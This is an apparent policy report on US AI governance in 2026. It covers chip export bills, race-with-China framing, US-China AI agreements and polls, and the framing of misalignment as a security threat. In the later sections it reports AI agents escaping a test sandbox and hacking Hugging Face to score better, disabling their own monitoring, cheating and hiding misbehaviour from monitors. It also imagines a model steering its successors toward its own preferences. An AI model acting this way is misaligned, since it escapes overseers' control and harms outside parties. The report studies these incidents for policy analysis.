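The three bills that leaders agreed to add to the defense bill would do the following, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*:

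- AI OVERWATCH would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips abroad, and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips.
- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips sent overseas.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of Dutch and Japanese chipmaking machines, after giving those governments 150 days to align their own controls.

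Neither chamber had voted on the combined package by December 5. Some conservatives, including former Republican congressman Todd Tiahrt, wanted the chip bills left out. Tiahrt argued in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) that Congress should protect American technology without harming the chip industry.

GAIN AI and the 2026 bills had the same security framing, so the framing cannot explain why Congress dropped GAIN AI and came close to passing the others. The opposition had changed. Reports of smuggling had embarrassed Nvidia, and at the hearing Banks remarked on Huang's apparent new support for legislation the company had spent millions fighting. Days earlier, Nvidia had announced that it would make many cloud companies abroad install software that can track its chips, so part of the Chip Security Act would require something Nvidia was already starting to do.

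Even if the package passes, its central ban might expire before the next president takes office. An eighteen-month ban starting at the beginning of 2027 would end in mid-2028, half a year before Trump's term does, and Congress would have to extend it if the government did not. The power to block other licenses could also be weak. If it works like congressional review of foreign arms sales, Trump could veto a vote against a sale, and opponents would need two-thirds of both chambers to override him.

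## What framing AI as a race with China does to regulation and cooperation

Rivalry with China helped chip controls win support in both parties. American companies and politicians also cite it to oppose rules on AI developers at home. Critics of framing AI as a race with China argue that it wins support for AI policy but makes AI more dangerous, because it gives each country a reason to skip precautions and to distrust the other's offers to cooperate.

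### From a named rival to a dropped rule

Suppose American developers are nine months ahead of Chinese ones, and Congress is considering a rule that would require three months of testing before each release. If the public debate is about beating China, opponents can say the rule would give up a third of the American lead. The precaution then looks like a concession to China, and Congress drops it. Chinese officials see American companies releasing models in a hurry and decide that long tests would put them too far behind. Americans take China's haste as proof that they were right to drop the rule. Both countries end up with less testing than they would have chosen if they had trusted each other.

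The weakest step in the argument is the claim that testing uses up the American lead over China. Developers can work on their next model while testers examine the current one, so three months of tests might delay a product by three months but barely slow research. Chinese companies that train their models on American models' answers would also have to wait for the release. A cap on the computing power used for training, however, would slow the research itself.

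*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), by Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, made an early version of the criticism. It distinguished the dangers of race rhetoric from those of an actual race. The rhetoric can discourage open discussion of risks and turn foreign colleagues into enemies, even if no government is racing. A real race also gives developers a reason to cut corners on safety, and winning it may give a small group great power over everyone else.

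### What companies told the White House

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Gilad Abiri (2025) calls the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race the "Regulation Sacrifice." Much of his evidence comes from letters that AI companies sent the White House in March 2025, when it asked for advice on what became the AI Action Plan.

OpenAI warned that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". It argued that state AI laws could weaken national security, and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government. Google described a "global AI competition" and asked for a federal law to override state laws on frontier models. Anthropic supported strengthening American "dominance" but also wanted federal agencies to be able to quickly assess any powerful AI system.

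The letters show that companies expected the China argument to work on Trump's officials, and that they used it to ask for things that would also save them money. The letters are weaker evidence that the argument determines policy. Abiri calls it "nearly irresistible", yet senators had heard it many times before they almost unanimously rejected the moratorium on state AI laws. Companies can also cite the rivalry when asking for more government testing, as Anthropic did in its letter.

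Abiri then questions the Regulation Sacrifice's assumptions that a lead will last, that rules badly slow innovation, and that racing makes a country safer. He points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 percent in thirteen months. Someone worried about China could reply that a shrinking lead makes each month more valuable. Abiri answers that a few months' advantage isn't worth a permanent loss of oversight.

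Abiri's strongest point is that if frontier models can help small groups make biological weapons or break into networks, an American company that releases such a model without checks arms the country's enemies. This is a national security argument for regulation. Abiri objects to equating security with speed, so an advocate could accept everything he says and still present a testing rule as protection against terrorists and hackers. The danger he describes comes mostly from treating China's progress as the threat, which is only one version of the national security framing.

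### When governments put the nation before humanity

The political scientist Nathan Sears (2023) studied ten attempts to present something as a threat to all of humanity, which securitization theorists call macrosecuritization. They included efforts to control nuclear weapons, ban biological weapons, close the ozone hole and limit climate change, as well as warnings about AI. In the cases that failed, Sears found that the great powers had come to see the issue as one of national survival. Protecting humanity from a weapon usually requires mutual restraint, but governments tended to choose to protect their own nations, which seems to require having more or better weapons than their rivals.

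In 1946, for example, the United States proposed putting atomic energy under an international authority. The Soviet Union would not give up its own bomb project while the Americans still had bombs. The plan failed, and an arms race followed.

Critics of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, see the same choice in his widely read 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He wrote that "superintelligence is a matter of national security, and the United States must win". He did discuss the danger of losing control of AI, but he worried most that China would steal an American model just before progress became explosive. He dismissed a pause in a few words. If Sears's thesis is right, this framing is the most likely to prevent the joint restraint that a threat to humanity would require.

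Sears's thesis has two weaknesses. First, his definition of failure includes an inadequate response by governments, so the finding that failed cases ended badly is partly true by definition. Second, national rivalry may not be what separated the failures from the successes. Sears counts the treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons and against biological weapons as at least partial successes, and the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated both during the Cold War. The successes may instead have come where there was little to give up. The superpowers kept their nuclear arsenals, and President Richard Nixon had already decided the United States could do without biological weapons. The Soviet Union signed the biological weapons treaty but secretly kept its program. Chemicals that damaged the ozone layer were also easier to give up because manufacturers found substitutes.

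How much a government would lose by accepting limits therefore explains the pattern about as well as framing does. This suggests that agreements on AI will be hard to reach, because the American and Chinese governments both expect to gain a great deal from the technology, as they did from the atomic bomb.

### Replies from people who take the race seriously

Defenders of the China framing rightly say that the rivalry exists whether or not advocates mention it. Smugglers would still take chips into China, and hackers would still try to steal models, if Americans said nothing. But that doesn't settle how much advocates should emphasize the rivalry. They can support protection against theft without claiming that the country that builds the most powerful AI first will win everything.

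The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated during the Cold War while still regarding each other as deadly enemies. They set up a hotline in 1963, a few months after the Cuban missile crisis had brought them close to nuclear war, and agreed to limit their missiles in 1972. Each could check the missile limits by counting launchers from satellites. Satellites can't count copies of an AI model or show how a company tested it, although large data centers are easier to find. An AI agreement that restrained development would therefore probably have to begin with chips and data centers.

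One reply is that a lead makes caution possible. Aschenbrenner argued that if the United States were one or two years ahead, it could spend perhaps six months making a dangerous system safe, which it could not do with a lead of only a month or two. Protecting models from theft therefore preserves time for safety research. On this view, the race and safety are compatible, provided that someone is eventually willing to slow down.

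Nobody can guarantee that willingness. A government that has told its citizens for years that their survival depends on staying ahead will find it hard to stop for six months when officials report a technical problem. The atomic bomb project is a discouraging precedent. The United States began it for fear of a German bomb and continued after learning that Germany was nowhere near having one. The reply would be more convincing if its supporters said in advance which test results should trigger a slowdown and who could order it.

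### Predictions that help bring about what they predict

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, a prominent AI safety advocate, published *Superintelligence Strategy* with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale. The paper proposed that great powers deter one another from building destabilizing AI by threatening to sabotage the projects. Leicht's *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation* focused less on this plan than on its assumption that security agencies would soon take charge of AI.

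Leicht thought this was far from certain. Private investors were already paying for AI development, and competition among companies was keeping the United States ahead. Nationalizing the work would be expensive and offend Trump's allies in the technology industry. When Trump announced Stargate, a $500 billion private investment in computing for OpenAI, he talked mostly about civilian uses.

Leicht argues that many of those who predict securitization would benefit from it. Large developers could use close ties with the government to keep out new competitors, and defense contractors would get more contracts. Safety advocates hope that Republicans who reject regulation of a commercial product might accept stricter control of a strategic one. Other people, he says, hear the predictions and rewrite their own proposals in security language so as not to be left behind. The policy debate soon becomes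 about how to securitize AI, with little discussion of whether to.

The American government has since moved in the predicted direction, most clearly in Trump's June 2026 memorandum. It is hard to know how much the predictions contributed, because AI also became more useful to armies and hackers, which would have drawn security agencies' attention anyway. Private companies still build the frontier models, as Leicht expected.

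Leicht warns that securitization is "irreversible" because a later government will struggle to undo it once information is classified, companies depend on defense contracts, and the Pentagon has a new item in its budget. Advocates of security framing hope for this kind of permanence, but it would protect a bad policy as well as a good one. Leicht overstates it, since presidents have closed security offices and loosened chip controls. But secrecy and contracts may last longer than the rules that advocates wanted them to protect.

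### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Race framing has not prevented all cooperation on AI between the United States and China. Officials from the two countries held their first formal talks on AI in May 2024, in Geneva. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American technology restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement. That November, Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

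Trump has gone further, although *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that he had described beating China as the main thing that mattered in AI. On September 20, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the United States and China alert each other to serious AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the proposal left out chip export controls.

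Xi visited Washington later that week, and the governments agreed to create the alert channel and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. They also agreed to speed up work on crisis communication between their militaries, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements about the dialogue, which are nearly identical, except that the White House wrote "SI" where the Chinese government wrote "AI".

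In early November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This exchange would be a small step toward the testing that race rhetoric supposedly makes impossible.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterward that they had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI. He gave two versions of the agreement in a single interview, quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). One was that humans should take part in "any military decisions" made by AI, and the other was that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. A drone choosing its own target in an ongoing battle might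 break the first rule but comply with the second.

Trump told NBC that he and Xi favored "at least minimum guardrails" for AI but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). The same day, he said he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) contrasts this with Xi's call for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control.

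These meetings count against the strongest version of the critics' claim. Trump reached more agreements on AI with China than Biden had, and he did so while competing hard. The Commerce Department tightened chip restrictions three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Both countries had reasons to avoid war, as the rivals in the Cold War did.

The agreements are thin, however. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that two days before the Shenzhen meeting, neither government had said publicly who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after a warning. Nothing in the agreements requires a developer to test a model or slow its work. The Straits Times reports that when Trump agreed to the alert channel in September, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. His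 reason matches critics' account of how rivalry leads a government to drop a rule. So far the two governments have agreed on measures that reduce the risk of misunderstanding without weakening either one's position in the race.

The idea of human control over military decisions has lasted through a change of president. Biden's agreement with Xi covered nuclear weapons. Trump dropped Biden's domestic ban on automating nuclear decisions in June 2026, but five months later he endorsed human control over a wider range of military decisions. However, a leader's promise at a summit is even easier to abandon than a presidential memorandum, and no treaty will bind the next president. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

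### Polls that make voters choose

Politicians often oppose AI rules because, they say, the United States must not fall behind China. In several polls, most voters who were asked to choose between AI rules and staying ahead of China chose the rules.

In June 2024, the AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit that favors slower AI development, surveyed 1,040 Americans, with a margin of error of 3.4 points, and TIME published the results. The polling company Change Research asked registered voters about similar trade-offs in March 2025 and April 2026. Its *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation* covers the 2025 survey, and Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) covers the 2026 one.

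| Poll | Sample | The choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, 2024 | 1,040 Americans | "Taking a careful controlled approach", or moving "as fast as possible to be the first country" with extremely powerful AI | 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans chose the careful approach |
| AI Policy Institute, 2024 | The same | Using the American advantage to stop any country from building powerful AI, or building it as fast as possible to outpace China | 50% to 23% |
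| Change Research, 2025 | 2,299 registered voters | "Strict rules to make AI safe and fair, even if it slows innovation", or fewer rules even if risk increases | 62% to 20%, with majorities in both parties and among independents for strict rules |
| Change Research, 2026 | 2,702 registered voters | Stricter rules, even if China might take the lead, or keeping the lead | A majority for stricter rules; more Republicans for them than against |

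In the 2025 survey, 65 percent of voters also considered it worthwhile to try to keep the American lead over China, including 80 percent of Republicans, 61 percent of independents and 53 percent of Democrats. Since 62 percent of the same voters wanted strict rules, at least 27 percent must have wanted both, and these voters see the two goals as compatible unless a pollster or politician makes them choose.

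The wording of the choices helps explain the large majorities. The AI Policy Institute defined its careful approach as preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States. Respondents who chose it were choosing protection from enemies, so the result is little evidence of support for rules against bias or loss of control. When the same poll described the more drastic policy of stopping every country from building powerful AI, support fell to half. Change Research's 2025 question described rules that would make AI "safe and fair", which few people would oppose, and gave slower innovation as the drawback without mentioning China. Its 2026 question is the most direct test because it named China as the country that might benefit.

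Even there, respondents gave up the lead only in a hypothetical trade-off. A senator deciding on a real bill would hear from companies that losing the lead was certain and from safety advocates that the danger was only possible. The polls do suggest that advocates need the China framing less to persuade the public than to persuade officials. To measure what the framing itself adds, a pollster could describe the same testing rule to everyone, telling half that it would keep dangerous tools from foreign enemies and half that it would prevent accidents.

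## Loss of control and misalignment presented as security threats

Chip bans and tests for weapons knowledge fit easily into national security policy because officials can name the enemies. Misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend, is harder to fit because security agencies try to find out who is behind a threat, what those people want, and how to deter or defeat them. A misaligned model could do as much damage as a foreign hacker without anyone having sent it, which would leave no government to punish.

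RAND, a research organization that often advises the American government, ran four exercises in 2025 in which players acted as the president's senior security advisers. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, explain that the players first learned of a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and power and water systems that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. They did not know who was responsible, and their preferred response depended on whom they suspected:

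- If China had done it, the attack was an act of war, and the United States should act first in places such as the Taiwan Strait.
- If terrorists had done it, the United States should build an international coalition, preferably with China in it.
- If an AI system was acting on its own, the United States needed China's help at once to lock down networks.

The players saw that these responses were incompatible. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that the culprits were uncontrolled AI agents with no known motives. They then wanted an analysis of the agents' psychology.

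Only 17 of the 50 players were current or former government officials, so the exercises are a rough guide to what a real administration would do. But they illustrate how officials who assume a human ordered the attack could start a war with the country whose help they need.

### Four ways to translate misalignment

Advocates who want security agencies to take misalignment seriously usually compare it to something the agencies already deal with.

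One way to present misalignment as a security threat is to compare an AI to an untrustworthy insider. An agency doesn't need to know why an employee might betray it before it limits which files the employee can open and logs what the employee does. The same precautions work for an AI agent with access to a company's computers. They would have been useful at OpenAI, which reported in October 2026 that agents working inside the company had been able to disable its monitoring. But investigators normally look for debts, grudges and foreign contacts, which a model does not have, and the threat of prison will not deter it. An agency can also do little to change the people it employs, so the comparison leaves out the most important remedy for misalignment, which is to train the model differently.

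Armed forces already test weapons for faults that no enemy caused, so treating a misaligned model as a faulty weapon gives them a familiar reason to test it. It also invites them to weigh reliability against speed. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth did so in a January 2026 memo, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (quoted in Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*). Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) warn in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* that AI models may behave better in testing than in use, which faulty shells do not.

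Describing a model as a target for sabotage puts the focus back on an enemy. Foreign spies could corrupt a model's training data so that it later misbehaves, and they would then be responsible for the misalignment. Congress has adopted this framing. According to Lawfare, the defense act for 2026 requires the National Security Agency to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by hostile states. Some of the same defenses would also make it harder for a model to copy itself out of a data center. But a developer could follow all the guidance and still produce a misaligned model through ordinary training.

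The RAND exercises also suggest comparing loss of control to a false alarm that leads to war. The comparison explains why even rivals should tell each other about accidents, and the alert channel that Trump and Xi agreed to create in September 2026 could serve that purpose. But it addresses what governments believe about an AI system and does little about the system itself. Even if Washington could use a perfect hotline to warn Beijing that an American model had escaped, both countries would still have to deal with the model.

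### What Gladstone asked for

The most ambitious attempt to make loss of control a subject of security policy began in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to VentureBeat, the State Department commissioned a report from Gladstone AI, founded by the brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris. The brothers consulted more than 200 people in governments, AI companies and other organizations.

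*Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024) presented both loss of control and the use of AI as a weapon as threats to national security, and compared the risks to those of weapons of mass destruction. It proposed starting with temporary safeguards that a president could impose without Congress, to allow time to establish a permanent regulator and, later, international law.

| What Gladstone asked for | Position in early December 2026 |
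|---|---|
| Export controls on the AI supply chain | In force, but looser for some chips |
| Temporary safety duties for developers | Biden's reporting duties ended in January 2025 |
| Federal money for safety and alignment research | Trump's AI Action Plan supported research on controlling AI |
| An agency that licenses frontier AI | Not created |
| Criminal and civil liability for AI harm | No general federal law |
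| An international agency to verify safeguards | Not created |

The export controls and the reporting requirements Biden imposed predated Gladstone's report, so they were not a result of it. The State Department paid for the report but did not endorse it, and the first page carried a disclaimer. Comparing AI to weapons of mass destruction did not persuade Congress to license private companies. Harris and colleagues called some of their own proposals unprecedented.

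### Deterrence and emergency plans

*Superintelligence Strategy*, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang published a year later, proposes deterrence by threat of sabotage and also covers loss of control. It argues that a country racing to build superintelligence threatens its rivals whether it keeps control of the system or loses it. This argument treats the country that builds the dangerous system as the adversary that loss of control otherwise lacks.

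The paper's influence is hard to judge. Governments would probably make threats of sabotage in private, so outsiders may not know whether any has adopted the proposal. The paper also recommended tracking advanced chips, which Congress is close to requiring, but reports of smuggling to China explain that step at least as well as the paper's influence does. Deterrence would in any case do little about smaller failures, such as a company's coding agent disabling its own monitor, because a government is unlikely to sabotage an American data center over one.

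Other researchers borrowed from disaster planning. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) listed loss of control first among three national security scenarios that the federal government should prepare for. Somani and colleagues at RAND found that there was no agreed threshold for treating a loss-of-control incident as an emergency, and that firewalls and malware scanners might not contain one. They recommended that developers hold regular drills and that governments consider mandatory incident reporting and whistleblower protection.

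Lawmakers have adopted the term "loss of control" faster than they have made plans to address it. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) found the term in a California law, a Senate bill and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but found no shared understanding of what it meant in practice. The House Armed Services Committee included an AI incident reporting program in its draft of the 2027 defense act, but that program is for the Defense Department, and most frontier models come from private companies.

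### A committee on advanced AI

Section 1535 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires the Pentagon to set up a committee of senior officials to prepare for AI systems more advanced than any that exist today. These include artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

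The Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee was called the Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee in an earlier bill, the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 2604* (2025). The final law's text, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), gives the committee six duties, two of which are about foreign adversaries. It does not mention misalignment or loss of control by name. The closest it comes is an instruction to assess whether people can override AI used in military operations.

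Basumallik and colleagues at LawAI are cautious about what the committee can achieve. Congress gave it no staff or budget of its own and required it to meet only once every three months. The Pentagon had to establish it by April 1, 2026, but at the end of June there was no public sign that it had done so. The committee owes Congress a report by January 31, 2027, and will expire eleven months later.

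Section 1533 of the same act requires the Pentagon to assess the AI models it uses, though not until January 2028. The assessments will cover systems with at least 500 users a year. Congress exempted systems still in research or testing, the stage when the Pentagon would have the best chance of catching a misaligned model before relying on it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally stop them from hacking and put them in an environment with no direct access to the internet. The models found a previously unknown flaw, got out, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, apparently to do better on the test. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* attributes that count to METR, an independent evaluator.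 Hugging Face stopped the attack before OpenAI traced it to its own test.

The incident was a cyberattack, since the models used stolen credentials to enter another company's systems. It was also a product failure, because OpenAI's containment and monitoring did not work. And OpenAI had temporarily lost control of its models, which were told to hack but not to attack an outside company.

In KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risks, said that if a foreign state had done what the models did, the United States would probably have called it cyber-espionage and eventually responded with an indictment or sanctions. Those responses do not work against software that an American company was testing.

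### How officials classified it

Politicians mostly linked the incident to powers they already had or laws they already wanted. The White House said Trump's technology adviser was monitoring the situation, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, had already proposed that the National Security Agency test powerful models before release, and he said the incident showed the need for such tests.

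The Republican chairman and senior Democrat of the House cybersecurity subcommittee treated the OpenAI incident as a security lapse, asking how the company secured and monitored its tests in a letter published by the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026). Greg Casar (2026), a House Democrat, wrote that "these are no ordinary cybersecurity incidents" and that they might have serious implications for national security. But after OpenAI replied, Casar (2026) criticized its "improper sandboxing and flawed cybersecurity practices", which are ordinary cybersecurity failings.

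Two senators came closer to calling the incident misalignment. Richard Blumenthal (2026), a Democrat, said the break-in could be a federal crime, but he was just as concerned that the agents had tried to avoid detection and that OpenAI's next model was harder to monitor. He wanted mandatory independent audits. Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an investigation through the Senate subcommittee on disaster management, which he chairs, and asked OpenAI's chief executive, "Who is held liable when AI goes rogue?" CyberScoop's *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* reports that the investigation will also cover claims that AI could threaten human existence.

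Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran's AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security step in during a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model does something risky that its developer did not intend. Officials could order a company to shut down a model that endangered human life or the economy. The definition does not require an enemy, even though the bill gives the power to a security department.

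State officials invoked older laws. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, said that "the AI weaponized itself", but the letter she and 14 other attorneys general sent to OpenAI raised possible violations of consumer protection and privacy law, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026).

California sued OpenAI on November 16. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta accused OpenAI's models of disobeying instructions, cheating, and trying to hide their misbehavior from monitors. The accusation describes misalignment well, but Bonta's legal claims are that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices and created a public nuisance, meaning a harm to rights that a whole community shares. OpenAI replied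 that the state was singling it out for a problem every major AI company had found.

Bonta also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, and had made only 27 public. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), he wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the practices, surrender any profits from them, and pay $2,500 for each proven violation of the state's Unfair Competition Law.

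California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, did not require OpenAI to report the break-in. KQED explains that developers must tell the state about critical safety incidents only if the incidents injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. The older laws Bonta is using fit the case better because they concern a company's conduct, so he does not need to identify an attacker or prove that a model had any intent.

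### How voters reacted to a real incident

The research firm Engagious ran dial tests of messages about AI risk in the weeks after OpenAI disclosed the break-in. Participants turned a dial up or down as they listened to show which lines they liked. Engagious held one round in late July and another in August, each with conservative and liberal men and women.

In July the script cited warnings from AI company heads Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not, according to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). By August more details of the break-in had come out, and Engagious replaced the warnings with the story of OpenAI's models escaping, hacking and deceiving people. Most participants had never heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reported a "sizable persuasive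 effect" and said that disasters that had sounded like scaremongering in July now seemed plausible.

Participants in the July round, however, already backed six measures whether or not they feared a catastrophe. These included tests by the Energy Department, mandatory incident reports, a way to switch off AI in a crisis, and tighter chip controls. Conservatives were more receptive to specific measures than to "more regulation". Some conservative men worried that China would not restrain itself if the United States did, and most of them favored a binding international agreement.

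Focus groups can show how people reason about a message, but they can't measure how many voters agree with it, because they are small, their members are not a random sample, and participants influence one another. Engagious also changed other parts of the script between rounds, dropping a poorly received claim that AI makes people dumber and acknowledging that the risks sounded like science fiction. Some of the improvement may have come from those edits.

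Engagious published its findings without disclosing a sponsor, the number of participants or their scores. It called the August script a "compelling narrative" for safety rules and dismissed many of the opposing arguments as weak, so the sponsor may well have been an advocacy group, but that is a guess.

The August story was close to a pure safety message because the danger came from an American company's own models. It still persuaded conservatives, the group that security framing is supposedly needed to reach. But the story was also about hacking, and Engagious did not compare it with a version that stressed national security. The tests suggest that a real incident persuades conservatives better than executives' warnings do, but they do not show whether security language would add anything.

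### Failures without an attack or an emergency

Critics of presenting misalignment as a security threat can point to failures that would never look like an attack. Suppose a developer uses a model to help train its successors, and over two years the model steers them toward its own preferences. If nobody dies, no network is breached and no foreign government benefits, a security agency would probably have no reason to investigate until the successors were in wide use.

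The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* considers a gradual loss of control, in which models gain influence over economic life, social life and decisions, more likely than a sudden one. Emergency powers are badly suited to a gradual loss. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) defines a catastrophe as something expected to kill at least dozens of people or cause billions of dollars in damage. Even the Hugging Face break-in would not meet that definition, nor would most failures inside a developer's own offices.

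Defenders of the security framing reply that it gets misalignment addressed in laws and institutions where it otherwise could not be. Congress passes a defense authorization act every year, while most AI bills fail. The advocacy group ARI says it helped keep the Pentagon's AI model assessments in the 2026 act during the final negotiations. In Britain, the AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, funds alignment research.

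Security policy can also address dangers that have no clear enemy. Basumallik and colleagues cite the Nunn-Lugar program, which began as a proposed amendment to a defense bill and helped secure and dismantle Soviet weapons after the Soviet Union collapsed. Much of the fear was that no one would be able to control the weapons and nuclear material, and Congress paid to prevent that before any attack had occurred.

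Misalignment can also get official attention without being presented as a security threat. Bonta used consumer and nuisance law to bring it to court. Trump's officials became more cautious about AI in June 2026, before the break-in. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) lists misbehaving models among the reasons, along with the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and models' growing skill at finding software flaws. The defense act has so far produced modest results, mainly a temporary committee without a budget and assessments that exclude systems still in development.

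Better drafting could fix part of this. A reporting rule could cover any model that bypasses its controls or hides its actions from monitors, even if no one is hurt and even in a private test. Lieu and Moran's definition of loss of control would work for such a rule, although their bill allows a model to be shut down only for threats to life or the economy. The rule would have covered the Hugging Face break-in, but it would still miss the model that slowly shapes its successors unless someone at the company noticed.

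## AI testing in intelligence, defense and energy agencies

Until 2026, an AI company that wanted the American government to test a new model usually went to the US institute, a small Commerce Department office. Trump then gave the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects military networks, the job of deciding which models are good enough at hacking to need special handling. Two senators want the Energy Department, which builds the country's nuclear weapons, to test the largest models. Both agencies have classified knowledge and far more money than the institute. But they keep much of their work secret, and they want to use the kind of AI they would be judging.

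### The order of June 2, 2026

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company at first shared it only with selected organizations. Mythos prompted Executive Order 14409, in which Trump also gave civilian agencies new cybersecurity duties, although the order does not name the model. The testing process, set out in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, has four steps:

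1. The NSA, the Treasury and the cybersecurity agency develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack, and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building qualifies. The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials.
3. The developer of a covered model can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with "other trusted partners".
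4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. A power company or bank, for example, could use early access to find and repair flaws in its own systems.

The 30 days end when the partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. If a developer planned to give partners a model on September 1 and release it to everyone on October 1, officials could start testing on August 2.

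Every step is voluntary for companies. Trump wrote that nothing in this part of the order authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials therefore cannot use this part to block a release, even if the test results are alarming, though Congress could still pass a licensing law.

The law firm Ropes & Gray considered it significant that an intelligence agency, rather than a civilian body such as NIST, would make the final decision. It also warned that voluntary programs tend to become effectively mandatory once most large companies join, because people come to see participation as part of taking reasonable care. So even if a new president cancelled the order, a developer might keep submitting models for testing because its customers and insurers had come to expect it.

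### The unpublished framework

The administration met its own August 1 deadline. Two days later, a White House official said the tests were final but did not immediately explain what they would measure or how officials would report the results, according to *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it. On September 10, CBS News found that the framework was still unpublished.

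The announcement came days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems. The new tests measure how well a model can hack, but they cannot show whether it will attack targets that nobody told it to attack, a question the break-ins raised.

In a September 9 letter, 28 organizations asked Trump to publish the framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). They ranged from the free-market group Americans for Prosperity to the left-leaning Center for American Progress. They argued that the public could not hold officials accountable for a process it could not see, and that Congress needed the details to write its own rules. They also feared that sharing the framework with only the largest companies would help those companies shape the market. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026)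 reported that the White House had largely left developers of open-source models, which anyone can download, out of its preview.

The coalition used security and competitiveness arguments too, telling Trump that more public debate would help the country keep its lead over China.

The signers accepted that some parts might have to stay secret. Developers could train their models to pass a published test, and published details of hacking exercises could help criminals. Neither reason justifies hiding who reviews a model, how long the review takes or whether a company can contest the result. Ropes & Gray noted that developers may not know in advance whether a model qualifies, and that the public can't comment on the criteria, as it usually could with a federal standard.

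Secrecy also makes it hard to judge how durable the program is. Suppose the NSA now reviews any model that scores at least 70 out of 100, and a later director secretly raises the threshold to 95. The order, the office and its budget could all remain in place while hardly any models qualified for review.

### The Super Intelligence Force

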